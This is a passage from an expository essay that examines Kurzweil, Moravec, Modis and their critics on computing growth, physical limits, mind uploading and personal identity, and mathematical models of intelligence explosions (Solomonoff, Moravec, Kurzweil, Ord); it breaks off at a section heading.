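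Cost per computation, which matters more to Kurzweil's argument, has also fallen slowly in recent years. In September 2020 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 at $699, rated at about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5080 of January 2025, the $999 card used earlier to check Moravec's forecast, performs only about a third more operations per dollar. After adjusting for inflation, the gain is about 60 per cent in more than four years, whereas Kurzweil reported in 2001 that computation per dollar was doubling every year. Retail prices include profits, and demand from AI companies has probably kept them high, so the cost of producing computation may have fallen faster than the retail price.

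Modis warned that "calculations per second per $1,000" combines two trends, rising performance and falling prices. The combined figure improves faster than either trend while both continue, but each can level off separately. Prices for this class of card have stopped falling and now rise every generation or two.

AI developers have made up for much of this by using less precise numbers, moving from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8 and, for some purposes, 4. But a number needs at least one bit, so developers can halve the precision only twice more.

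### How far away the physical limits are

Energy sets one limit on computation. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The RTX 5080 graphics card draws up to 360 watts, so it uses about 6 × 10⁻¹² joules for each 32-bit operation, two billion times Landauer's minimum for a single bit. But ordinary circuits erase many bits in each operation. If they erase between 1,000 and 10,000, the card uses between 200,000 and 2 million times the minimum, which leaves room for about 18 to 21 doublings in efficiency.

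Present technology will probably reach its own limit well before then. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that processors built from today's kind of transistor could become roughly 200 times more efficient. That is fewer than eight doublings, which would take about 19 years at one doubling every two and a half years. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms. In the newest designs, current flows through sheets of silicon about 5 nanometres thick, or a few dozen layers of atoms.

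Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. In principle a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could use less energy, though nobody has built a competitive one. Quantum mechanics sets a much higher limit by restricting how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change from one state to another. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that rate, a machine would have to turn all its mass into energy and would resemble a nuclear explosion. The graphics card would need about 120 more doublings to reach Lloyd's limit.

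Kurzweil's most distant forecasts, of 10⁵⁰ calculations a second and beyond, are on the scale of Lloyd's limit. Modis thought computing power would stop growing at least 25 powers of ten lower, mostly because people would stop wanting more, just as they stopped demanding ever faster cars. So far, demand for AI computing shows no sign of leveling off.

Physics therefore guarantees that growth in computing will end, but the basic limits are far above Modis's tenfold. Even the nearer limit for present transistors may be high enough for the futurists. If the card became 200 times more efficient and drew the same power, it would perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate for the brain. A ceiling can rule out transcendence only if it is low, and a limit on hardware doesn't by itself limit what better software could do with that hardware.

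### What would separate replacement from saturation

Kurzweil can accept the limits of silicon and still argue, from his law of accelerating returns, that another technology will replace it. Modis replies that a series of S-curves often forms one larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Each wave levelled off, and although new waves of chemical discovery followed, the number of stable elements limited how many chemists could find.

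In Modis's model, the waves start small and short, grow larger and longer towards the middle of the large curve, and then become smaller and shorter again. He therefore treats shortening product cycles as a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted. In 2012 he concluded that Microsoft Windows was about 70 to 80 per cent exhausted, because Windows XP had lasted longest before its replacement and the next two versions had lasted little more than half as long. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

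A more serious problem with the method is that Kurzweil also expects shorter cycles and takes them as a sign of acceleration, so their length can't settle the dispute. Comparing the size of the gains can settle it. If replacement works as Kurzweil says, each new technology should multiply performance by at least as much as the last one did, or arrive soon enough to make up the difference. If Modis is right, the gains should shrink along with the cycles.

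The choice of measure matters just as much. The clock speed of desktop processors rose from a few megahertz around 1980 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but only to about 6 gigahertz in the following twenty years. No new technology restored the old rate. Because manufacturers moved to parallel processors, a chart of total calculations shows growth continuing through a new technology, while a chart of clock speed shows it levelling off. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that plenty of technologies have broken Kurzweil's law and that he doesn't mention them. A fair test would require choosing the technologies and measures in advance and counting the cases where no successor arrived.

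The population case suggests watching the percentage growth rate instead of the total, since the slowdown appeared in the rate about thirty years before the total fell behind the formula. But a falling rate may not be permanent. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth broke a loop in which more people produced more technology, and that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers.

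Transistor density and computing performance per dollar are both growing more slowly than they used to, as Modis would expect. Kurzweil would expect their growth rates to recover when a new technology replaces the current one. Chip makers plan to stack transistors in the 2030s, and researchers are working on circuits that use light or superconductors. If one of these technologies made performance per dollar double every year or two again for a decade, that would be strong evidence for Kurzweil's view. If each new technology improves performance by less than the one before, despite growing research budgets, then growth is levelling off across the whole series of technologies.

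## Objections to calling growth transcendence

Even if Kurzweil is right that new technologies will keep computing power growing exponentially for decades, far more capable machines wouldn't necessarily take people beyond the human condition. Someone who owns a better computer still ages and dies. If only the machines advance, "transcendence" just means that they have overtaken us. For people to transcend the human condition, they would have to gain the machines' abilities and still be themselves. Moravec and Kurzweil both thought people could do this by replacing the brain, either all at once or a little at a time.

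### Moravec's operation

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the clump and the program, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the clump and starts on the next one. By the end, the whole mind runs on a computer, though the patient has never lost consciousness.

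Moravec considered this a real and desirable possibility, because he was sure that superintelligent machines would otherwise exclude us from everything interesting. He can't have meant the details literally. A brain of 100 billion neurons contains a billion such clumps, so testing each for one second would take more than thirty years. *After Life* (Moravec 1989) instead has the surgeon work through the brain in layers.

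The operation relies on what Moravec called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever material supports them. On the rival view, body identity, a person lasts only as long as the original body does. Moravec compared a person to a message. If a thousand books contain the sentence "I am not jelly", there is still only one message, and it survives until the last copy is gone. He thought that two identical copies of a person are likewise one person until their experiences differ. In his view, nothing would be lost if one of them were destroyed immediately, but destroying one after a year would be murder. He admitted that nobody could say exactly when the second person begins.

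The button test can't show that the finished machine is conscious, or that it is the same person as the patient. If the program reproduces the clump's signals exactly, the patient will speak and move as before, and so will report no difference even if some experience has disappeared.

### Whether a copy is the same person

In Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider called uploading suicide, saying, "You wouldn’t be conscious, and it wouldn’t be you."

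Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, used a similar gradual operation to argue that the machine would be conscious. If consciousness disappeared during the operation, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, could end consciousness entirely. If it faded, some patients might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can also accept one of the strange outcomes, and no instrument could prove them wrong.

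Even a conscious copy might be someone else. Chalmers imagines a scan that doesn't harm the original, so there is now a biological Dave and a digital one. Most people would say that the biological Dave still owns Dave's house. But if the digital Dave isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into Dave. Kurzweil acknowledges this problem in *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, where he writes that he "may beg to differ" if people tell him one morning that they copied him overnight and no longer need his old body.

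Moravec would say that both are Dave until they diverge. But they diverge almost immediately, and once their thoughts differ they can't both be Dave, because they would then have to be the same person as each other. Chalmers thinks the best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote about people splitting in two. Parfit holds that neither successor is strictly identical to Dave, but that each continues his memories, plans and character, and that this continuity is what matters in survival. This reply preserves most of what Moravec wanted without claiming that the two successors are the same person.

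Gradual replacement gives the optimist a better case. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single operation seems enough to kill him, and if none does, he survives. A pessimist can answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he is unsure whether they would survive scanning and copying.

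Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that the speed at which a person's neurons are replaced can't determine whether the person survives. They calculated that replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. A surgeon could work faster and faster until the replacement was instantaneous, and there is no speed at which the patient should suddenly stop surviving. They concluded that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must either both preserve the person or both fail to.

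Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed does matter for ordinary objects. A tree can replace its parts over the years and remain the same tree, but if all its cells were destroyed and replaced at once, the result would be a different tree. This is because the existing parts help cause the tree's later condition when the change is gradual, but do little or nothing to cause it when the change is sudden. If people persist in the same way, Moravec's surgeon might preserve the patient even though Moravec's quicker alternative, a single scan and a new body, would not.

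Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a teleporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. In a 2020 follow-up that covered uploading itself, about 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent chose death. A survey can't settle the question, but forecasts of transcendence by uploading assume that the person survives, and most of the philosophers surveyed did not accept this.

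### How much of the person would remain

The pattern view could also undermine the reason for wanting to upload. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that people want to become posthuman because they care whether they themselves will be alive. Parfit thought this concern made sense only if identity were a deep fact, like having an indivisible soul. If identity is just a pattern, uploading may be possible, but it shouldn't matter much whether the result is you. A deeper kind of identity would matter a great deal, but nobody has a good reason to think that copying a pattern would preserve it.

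A futurist could answer that the continuity is worth having for its own sake, whatever we call it. Parfit accepted that it makes sense to want someone in the future to remember your life and carry out your plans. But he gave such continuity much less weight than people normally give their own survival, and even less as it weakens.

In Moravec's forecast, the continuity does weaken almost to nothing. Uploaded people would trade memories and skills, and in the long run each would "remember mostly other people's experiences". By the standard of pattern identity, the original person has then gradually ceased to exist. Moravec accepted this, writing that all development can be seen as "incremental death and new birth". He had proposed uploading so that living people could share in what came next, but he also believed that human involvement would matter little in the long run, which removes much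 of the reason to upload.

Kurzweil replies that "human" doesn't mean "biological". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he asks where a critic would draw the line. He considers a person with an artificial heart or a brain implant still human, and he finds no number of nanobots in the brain, from ten to 500 million, at which a person would stop being human. The book's subtitle fits this view, since it refers to humans transcending biology, and on his account they remain human when they do.

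This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a single implant makes a person less human, but it doesn't show that nothing important changes along the way. Some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Unlike Kurzweil, Moravec drew a line, saying in a 1993 article quoted in Filiss, *Uploading*, that a mind freed from any body "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss treats this as the end of pattern identity, which goes too far, since a person might survive a change without remaining human. But it does mean that the two best-known advocates of transcendence disagree about whether those who achieve it would still be human.

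### Hayles on information without a body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to the idea that a mind could be removed from a body. She began *How We Became Posthuman* with her reaction to Moravec's operation, which she called "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare".

Hayles (1999), in *How We Became Posthuman*, traced the idea to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information separately from whatever carries it. Shannon wanted to measure how much a communication channel could transmit, and for that purpose a message contains the same information in copper wire as in ink. The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed that the definition include the change a message makes in its recipient. That was much harder to measure, and Shannon's definition prevailed. Hayles argued that it was then a small step to imagine information as "a kind of bodiless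 fluid" that could flow between containers without losing anything.

Hayles compared Moravec's operation, meant to show that machines can hold a human consciousness, with the Turing test, meant to show that they can think. In her view, both men left the body out at the start and then concluded that they didn't need it. Turing's judge sees only typed messages, and Moravec's surgeon copies the brain's signals and lets the rest die. She held that the kind of thinking a creature does depends on its body. Filiss gives emotion as an example, since fear or joy involves breathing, heart rate, hormones and muscles as well as the brain.

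Moravec can reply that he only needs a different carrier for the information, one that does the same job. He gives his patient a new body, and engineers could simulate hormones and a heartbeat as well. This seems right, and part of Hayles's objection then becomes a reason to simulate more than the brain. But Moravec based his estimate of the necessary computing power on the brain alone, so the larger simulation would need more than he estimated. He also goes further than this reply allows when he asks, near the end of his 1986 essay, whether a mind that is "ultimately a mathematical abstraction" needs hardware at all. That is very close to the view Hayles attributes to him.

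According to *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of her book, Hayles hoped for a posthuman future that keeps the body, and her nightmare is a culture of posthumans who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories". Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, summarises her charge that Moravec's picture revives the worst parts of the inherited idea of the human that academic posthumanists reject, above all its neglect of the body. If she is right, Moravec wants to transcend the human condition while keeping a doubtful theory of what humans are. Her criticism applies to his ideal and his concept of a person, not to his forecast for computers.

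### The resemblance to religious apocalypse

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci traced these forecasts to a different source, early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of that writing: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. For example, Paul tells the Corinthians that the perishable body must become imperishable. Similarly, Moravec's patient wakes in a "shiny new body" and keeps backup copies in case of death.

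Geraci and Robinson note that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld thought the promises of posthuman writers conflicted with most Christian ideas of transcendence. In the ancient texts, God brings about the new world, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil expect engineers to build it.

Geraci made the stronger claim in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that belief in uploading and transcendent machines is "the result of" Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs. The structure these beliefs share is weak evidence for that, because people who fear death might arrive at similar hopes independently. Showing a cause would require evidence about how particular writers came to their views.

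Even if Geraci is right about what led people to make these forecasts, the forecasts could still be true, since the price of computing doesn't depend on what influenced its forecasters. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci says that the parallels with apocalyptic visions cast doubt on transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, because no such vision has yet come true. But he grants that Moravec and Kurzweil have a stronger basis for their claims than someone reporting a vision in the night, since anyone can measure technical progress.

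The failed prophecies count against some forecasts more than others. Moravec's prediction of cheap hardware resembles other extrapolations of computing prices, which have often done fairly well. Promises that death will end within the lifetime of the person making them have a much worse record. The resemblance to prophecy is also a reason to discount the popularity of these ideas, because people would find an escape from death attractive whether or not the evidence was good.

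### Objections to the forecast

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier disputed the link between faster hardware and greater intelligence. In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), he argued that software was becoming slower and more bloated as processors improved, and that a small error could still bring down a large program. Kurzweil replied that speech recognition software had improved greatly: a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 by 2000. He also expected future programs to be less fragile because they would organise themselves more like brains. The success of neural networks suggests that Kurzweil was closer to the truth, although these systems still make mistakes that no competent person would make.

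Another of Lanier's arguments has aged better. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he pointed out that when a machine seems as intelligent as a person, the machine may have improved or the person may have lowered their standards. Geraci similarly suggests that automatic email replies may satisfy people only because they have come to expect so little from one another's messages. This possibility is a serious problem for tests that rely on a human's impression, including the one in Kurzweil's bet. It matters much less where people can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof.

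In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2008) doubted that progress was accelerating. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made much less difference. A chart of computing power doesn't measure such changes in people's lives. But a smaller effect doesn't prove that technology has slowed, because after an 80 per cent fall in child mortality, even perfect medicine could save only a quarter as many children as that fall did.

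Nordmann's main example of careless extrapolation was enthusiasts' projection that communication through brain-computer interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. It extrapolated from a rise in speed from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. Nordmann called the projection a fantasy, because sending each bit took great concentration and nobody knew how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a paralysed woman with surgical implants had communicated at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation, with about a quarter of the words wrong. The enthusiasts were too early, but Nordmann underestimated how far engineers could get without reading thoughts. The implants picked up signals from the woman's attempts to speak, so she didn't have to concentrate on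 each letter.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in 2011 that only particular operations grow exponentially. Machines took over arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each had its own period of rapid growth. Nobody had shown that "intelligence in general" was growing in the same way, and Szabo doubted that any such thing existed, even in humans. He expected specialised machines to beat a general one in the market, just as specialised workers and firms beat generalists.

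His market prediction has held up poorly, because general-purpose AI systems have displaced many of the narrow tools that preceded them. His doubts about measurement have held up better, because exponential growth in calculations per dollar still isn't exponential growth in intelligence. He also predicted that machines would learn much faster on tasks that a computer could accurately simulate than on others. This may help explain why AI is better at programming, where a computer can run the code and test it, than at housework. On this view, machines might far surpass people in some activities while remaining behind in others, with no single moment of transcendence.

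### Objections to the values

Whether the forecast is correct is a separate question from whether the future it describes is desirable. Nordmann objected to the values as well as the extrapolation. He thought that dreams of a magical transformation drew public debate away from the problems that existing technology was causing.

Futurists answer that death is also a present problem. Weir quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that 150,000 people die every day without access to technologies that might make them posthuman. On that view, ignoring the possibility is irresponsible. But the number of lives at stake depends on how likely the technology is to work and how likely people are to survive using it, so the moral argument is no stronger than the forecast and the theory of identity it relies on.

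In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the effort to build AGI rests on ideals from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism. One link between transhumanism and eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and led the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also say that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that developers use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape accountability.

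Neither Huxley's views nor Paul's letters determine what present-day transhumanists believe. Transhumanists such as Max More insist on individual choice, whereas many eugenicists favoured compulsory sterilisation. That difference is important, but Moravec's account makes the choice look less free, even without compulsion. He wrote that the incentive to replace one's own talents with better ones would be "overwhelming", and that people who didn't keep up would be left out.

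Gebru and Torres also make a practical objection that doesn't depend on this history or on whether anyone ever uploads a mind. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because they can develop safety protocols for those. Jaiswal (2025), summarising their paper, highlights the problem of a system whose applications are "undefined". Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose machine might do. Developers can still test for particular dangers, so this is a reason for caution more than a proof that general systems can't be safe.

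Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, makes both kinds of objection in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Kurzweil treats a temporary trend in computing as a law of nature, and that neuroscience gives little support to the idea of uploading. His objection about values is that the promise of transcendence lets the technology billionaires who embrace it reduce social problems to technical ones and present the growth of their companies as a moral duty. Their financial interest doesn't make the forecast false. But if it came true, Becker's worry would become more urgent, because the companies that owned the machines would have a great deal of say over who could use them to escape death and on what terms.

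## Whether the equations give an exponential, something faster or an infinity

People who reject the word "transcendence" can still ask how fast machines would improve once they were improving themselves. Good gave no formula for his explosion, and Sandberg notes that Vinge's 1993 essay contains no quantitative model either. Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff did write equations. Some of these give an ordinary exponential, some grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date, and some reach infinity on a definite date. A small change in the assumptions can turn one kind into another.

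### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In Yudkowsky's example from the 1998 exchange about Vinge, computers that do their own research double their speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. At the end of each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the original, where t is the number of years since the start. This formula reaches infinity at t = 4.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to Solomonoff, although the series of halvings comes from Yudkowsky's 1996 version. Hanson (1996) objected in an email that computer power is not the same as smartness. In another email, headed *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, and added that his example included increases in speed but not in intelligence. Chalmers treats a speed explosion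 and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

Solomonoff's own model was more careful. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the point at which machines can do computer science about as well as people. He let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. His two assumptions were:

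- dc/dt = Rx. The community grows faster when there is more money or when computing is cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. He set A so that a community of the original size would halve the cost every four years.

Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The square appears because a larger community makes computing cheaper sooner, and cheaper computing lets the same budget add members faster. Once c is large, doubling it makes growth four times as fast, and c reaches infinity in a finite time.

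Solomonoff calculated that time for three budgets. If the money spent in a year could buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices (R = 1), the infinity comes after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.51 years. Any steady budget above zero eventually leads to the infinity.

He also tried to date the infinity. In 1985 he guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million and would become a thousand times cheaper in about forty years. Ten thousand such machines, roughly matching the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 million. If someone began spending $10 million a year at that point, around 2025, the infinity would come about 11 years later.

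Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He forecast that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equation, c passes 100 only about six weeks before the infinity, so he could discard the last six weeks of the curve and keep the forecast. But the forecast still requires computing to keep getting cheaper through technologies that nobody had yet discovered, and for those, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

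### Moravec's equations for people and computers

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to two quantities, the world's knowledge W and the speed of computers V. He assumed that each additional unit of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor, and he chose his units so that V = exp(W). What happens next depends on who does the research:

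1. If people do all of it at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1. Knowledge is then W = t and speed is V = exp(t), an ordinary exponential like Moore's law.
2. If computers do all of it, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V = exp(W). Rearranging gives exp(−W) dW = dt, and integrating gives exp(−W) = −t, if the clock is set so that the infinity falls at t = 0. Speed is then V = −1/t for all times before zero.
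3. If people keep working and computers add to their efforts, dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1).

In the second case, the speed is 0.1 when ten units of time remain before the infinity, 1 when one unit remains and 10 when a tenth of a unit remains. This is the same type of curve as the four-year series, and nearly the same curve that von Foerster fitted to world population.

Moravec thought the third case was the most realistic, but the infinity would be hard to predict. If people working alone double the speed of computers every eighteen months, one unit of t is about 2.2 years. Six and a half years before the infinity, computers are only about 5 per cent faster than people working alone would have made them. Computers do not contribute as much to research as people do until the last eighteen months. A straight line drawn through the earlier data on a logarithmic scale would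 fit very well.

He soon decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". The equation holds if discoveries are independent. A better algorithm might halve the work, a better processor design might double the computation from the same number of circuits, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many into the same space. Together these would give an eightfold gain. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computing.

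Moravec therefore weakened the assumption to see when the infinity would disappear. It remained when he replaced W with its square root, and then with its fourth root. It disappeared only when he assumed simple proportion, V = W, which gives an exponential. He then assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that V = W². With people still contributing, the solution is W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. Moravec had not expected an infinity in this range.

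### An exponent slightly above one

Four years later he found a cleaner way to show how little it takes. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considered a quantity x that starts at 1 and obeys:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

The exponent is 2 when n = 1, 1.1 when n = 10 and 1.01 when n = 100. Dividing both sides by the power of x and integrating gives x^(−1/n) = (n − t)/n, so the solution is:

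x = (n/(n − t))^n

This becomes infinite at t = n. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1, the curve approaches exp(t) and the infinity occurs later. The infinity disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. The table compares the exponential with two of these curves.

| t | Exponential, exp(t) | Exponent 1.01 (n = 100) | Exponent 1.1 (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 148 | 169 | 1,024 |
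| 9 | 8,103 | 12,470 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,026 | 37,649 | Infinite |

The last column is only about 5 per cent above the exponential at t = 1, but it is seven times as high at t = 5 and more than a million times as high at t = 9. If x starts by doubling every eighteen months, it reaches infinity in about 22 years with an exponent of 1.1 and in about 216 years with an exponent of 1.01. Nobody has grounds for expecting an exponent to hold steady for two centuries, so the second infinity is of little more than mathematical interest.

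Economists use the same family of equations, usually written dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of capability. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1, exponential if r is 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time if r is above 1. No equation in this family gives growth that is faster than exponential but always stays finite. Economists call the exponential a knife-edge case because it requires r to be exactly 1.

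### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil wanted growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In his 2001 model, as Sandberg sets it out, technology improves knowledge and knowledge improves technology, each in simple proportion, which gives an exponential. Kurzweil then added computing resources that grow exponentially by themselves, which gave a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate grows exponentially. Sandberg doubts that the resources would grow independently of knowledge. If knowledge also helped to increase them, for example by enriching the economy that pays for them, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

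In a later exchange with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil defended a double exponential on different grounds. The equation was:

dk/dt = k(1 + log k)

Here k is knowledge, which starts at 1, and log is the natural logarithm. If y = 1 + log k, the equation becomes dy/dt = y, so y is an ordinary exponential. Therefore k = exp(exp(t) − 1), which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date.

Kurzweil found it hard to justify raising knowledge to any power above 1, but he thought he could justify a logarithm by comparing knowledge to a network. When the number of internet users doubles, twice as many people benefit, but the internet doesn't become twice as useful to each of them. He guessed that its value to each person rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users is n log n. Doubling the users from one million to two million would then make the network about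 2.1 times as valuable. Under Metcalfe's formula, which values a network at n², it would be four times as valuable. Knowledge that grew in the same way as Metcalfe's formula would reach infinity.

The comparison is plausible for networks, but it concerns what a network is worth to its users, while the equation depends on how much faster researchers discover things when they already know more. A small change to the factor can also change the result. Moravec showed that squaring Kurzweil's factor, giving dx/dt = x(1 + log x)², brings the infinity back, at t = 1. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm instead of squaring gives a triple exponential, which stays finite. Moravec kept adding logarithms and found that each extra layer gave faster growth without an infinity.

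Kurzweil also argued that an infinity is implausible in itself. As Ord quotes him, he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This is a good reason to believe that an equation that reaches infinity at a particular date will fail before that date, but a weak reason to prefer a different equation until then. Sandberg draws a comparison with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Both produce infinities under some conditions, which mark the limits of the theories, but physicists still use them outside those conditions.

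Growth without an infinity can still be very fast. At t = 5, Moravec's curve with an exponent of 1.1 has reached 1,024, while Kurzweil's, which has no infinity, has reached about 10⁶⁴. Kurzweil's curve grows at a higher percentage rate until the quantity passes roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ times its starting value, and Moravec's overtakes it only just before t = 10. The size of the constants would matter much more to anyone living through either process than whether the curve has an infinity.

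Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec could settle the question from past data. Kurzweil thought the historical record might be enough to support a double exponential. He tentatively ruled out faster growth because infinite information seemed so unlikely, not because the record contradicted it. Moravec noted in 1999 that the curve V = −1/t "might be mistaken for exponential" as late as one unit before it reaches infinity.

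### Generation time

In his 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Ord asks what exactly separates equations that reach infinity from those that don't. For a smooth process the answer depends on how long each doubling takes:

- In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many take forever.
- In Kurzweil's equation successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of some starting time. These get shorter, but their sum still passes every limit.
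- With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. The sum is finite, so the curve reaches infinity.

More generally, if dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity. This time is finite only if the integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He finds the middle case believable if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of how many others there are. He worked this out independently, then found that Kurzweil had justified the same formula in the same way. But he thinks the range of equations between an exponential and an infinity is narrow, as long as the process is smooth.

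AI self-improvement happens in steps, because each system helps to build a successor whose greater ability can't be used until the successor exists. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often can't hear such short steps, and engineers can treat the rise as continuous. In AI development, the steps may last months or years.

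If the generation time, the time one pass round the loop takes, never falls below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains, because only a finite number of passes fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity at t = 1. If the same rule applies once per unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five passes, which is double-exponential growth but always finite.

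Ord proves that an infinity in a process made of steps requires two things:

1. The generation times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. He calls this the Zeno condition, since it lets infinitely many steps happen in a limited time.
2. The gains must add up to more than any limit. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Chalmers's example meets both, because each machine designs another that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and repeated gains of 10 per cent pass every limit. It would fail the second condition if each gain were half the last, as in the earlier counterexample to Good's argument. There would also be no infinity if the generation times shrank only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, however fast the gains grew.

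The first condition is more demanding for real machines, since the gains can even shrink from one pass to the next. In one of Ord's examples, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, so A becomes infinite after about 100.6 units of time. But after 100 units the total gain is only about 516. A process that doubled every unit of time would never become infinite, but by then it would have grown by a factor of about 10³⁰. Ord's theorem correctly and usefully describes when an infinity can occur, but a process that meets its conditions may grow much more slowly for nearly all its history than one that doesn't.

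Falling doubling times don't prove that an infinity is coming either. If each pass takes three months and successive passes multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time within each pass falls from three months to six weeks, then three weeks, then about eleven days. These times halve as they do in Solomonoff's series, but capability always stays finite because each pass still takes three months. Ord gives a similar warning about growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, which readers of the economic models might take for the start of a curve with an infinity. If the pattern continued, A would grow as exp(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but always finite.

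Ord's result doesn't depend on research proceeding in distinct generations, which developers might call unrealistic because many projects overlap. He also considers smooth growth in which the present rate depends on capability at some earlier time. With a fixed delay, this growth can also be super-exponential but can't reach infinity.

### Solomonoff's case with a three-month floor

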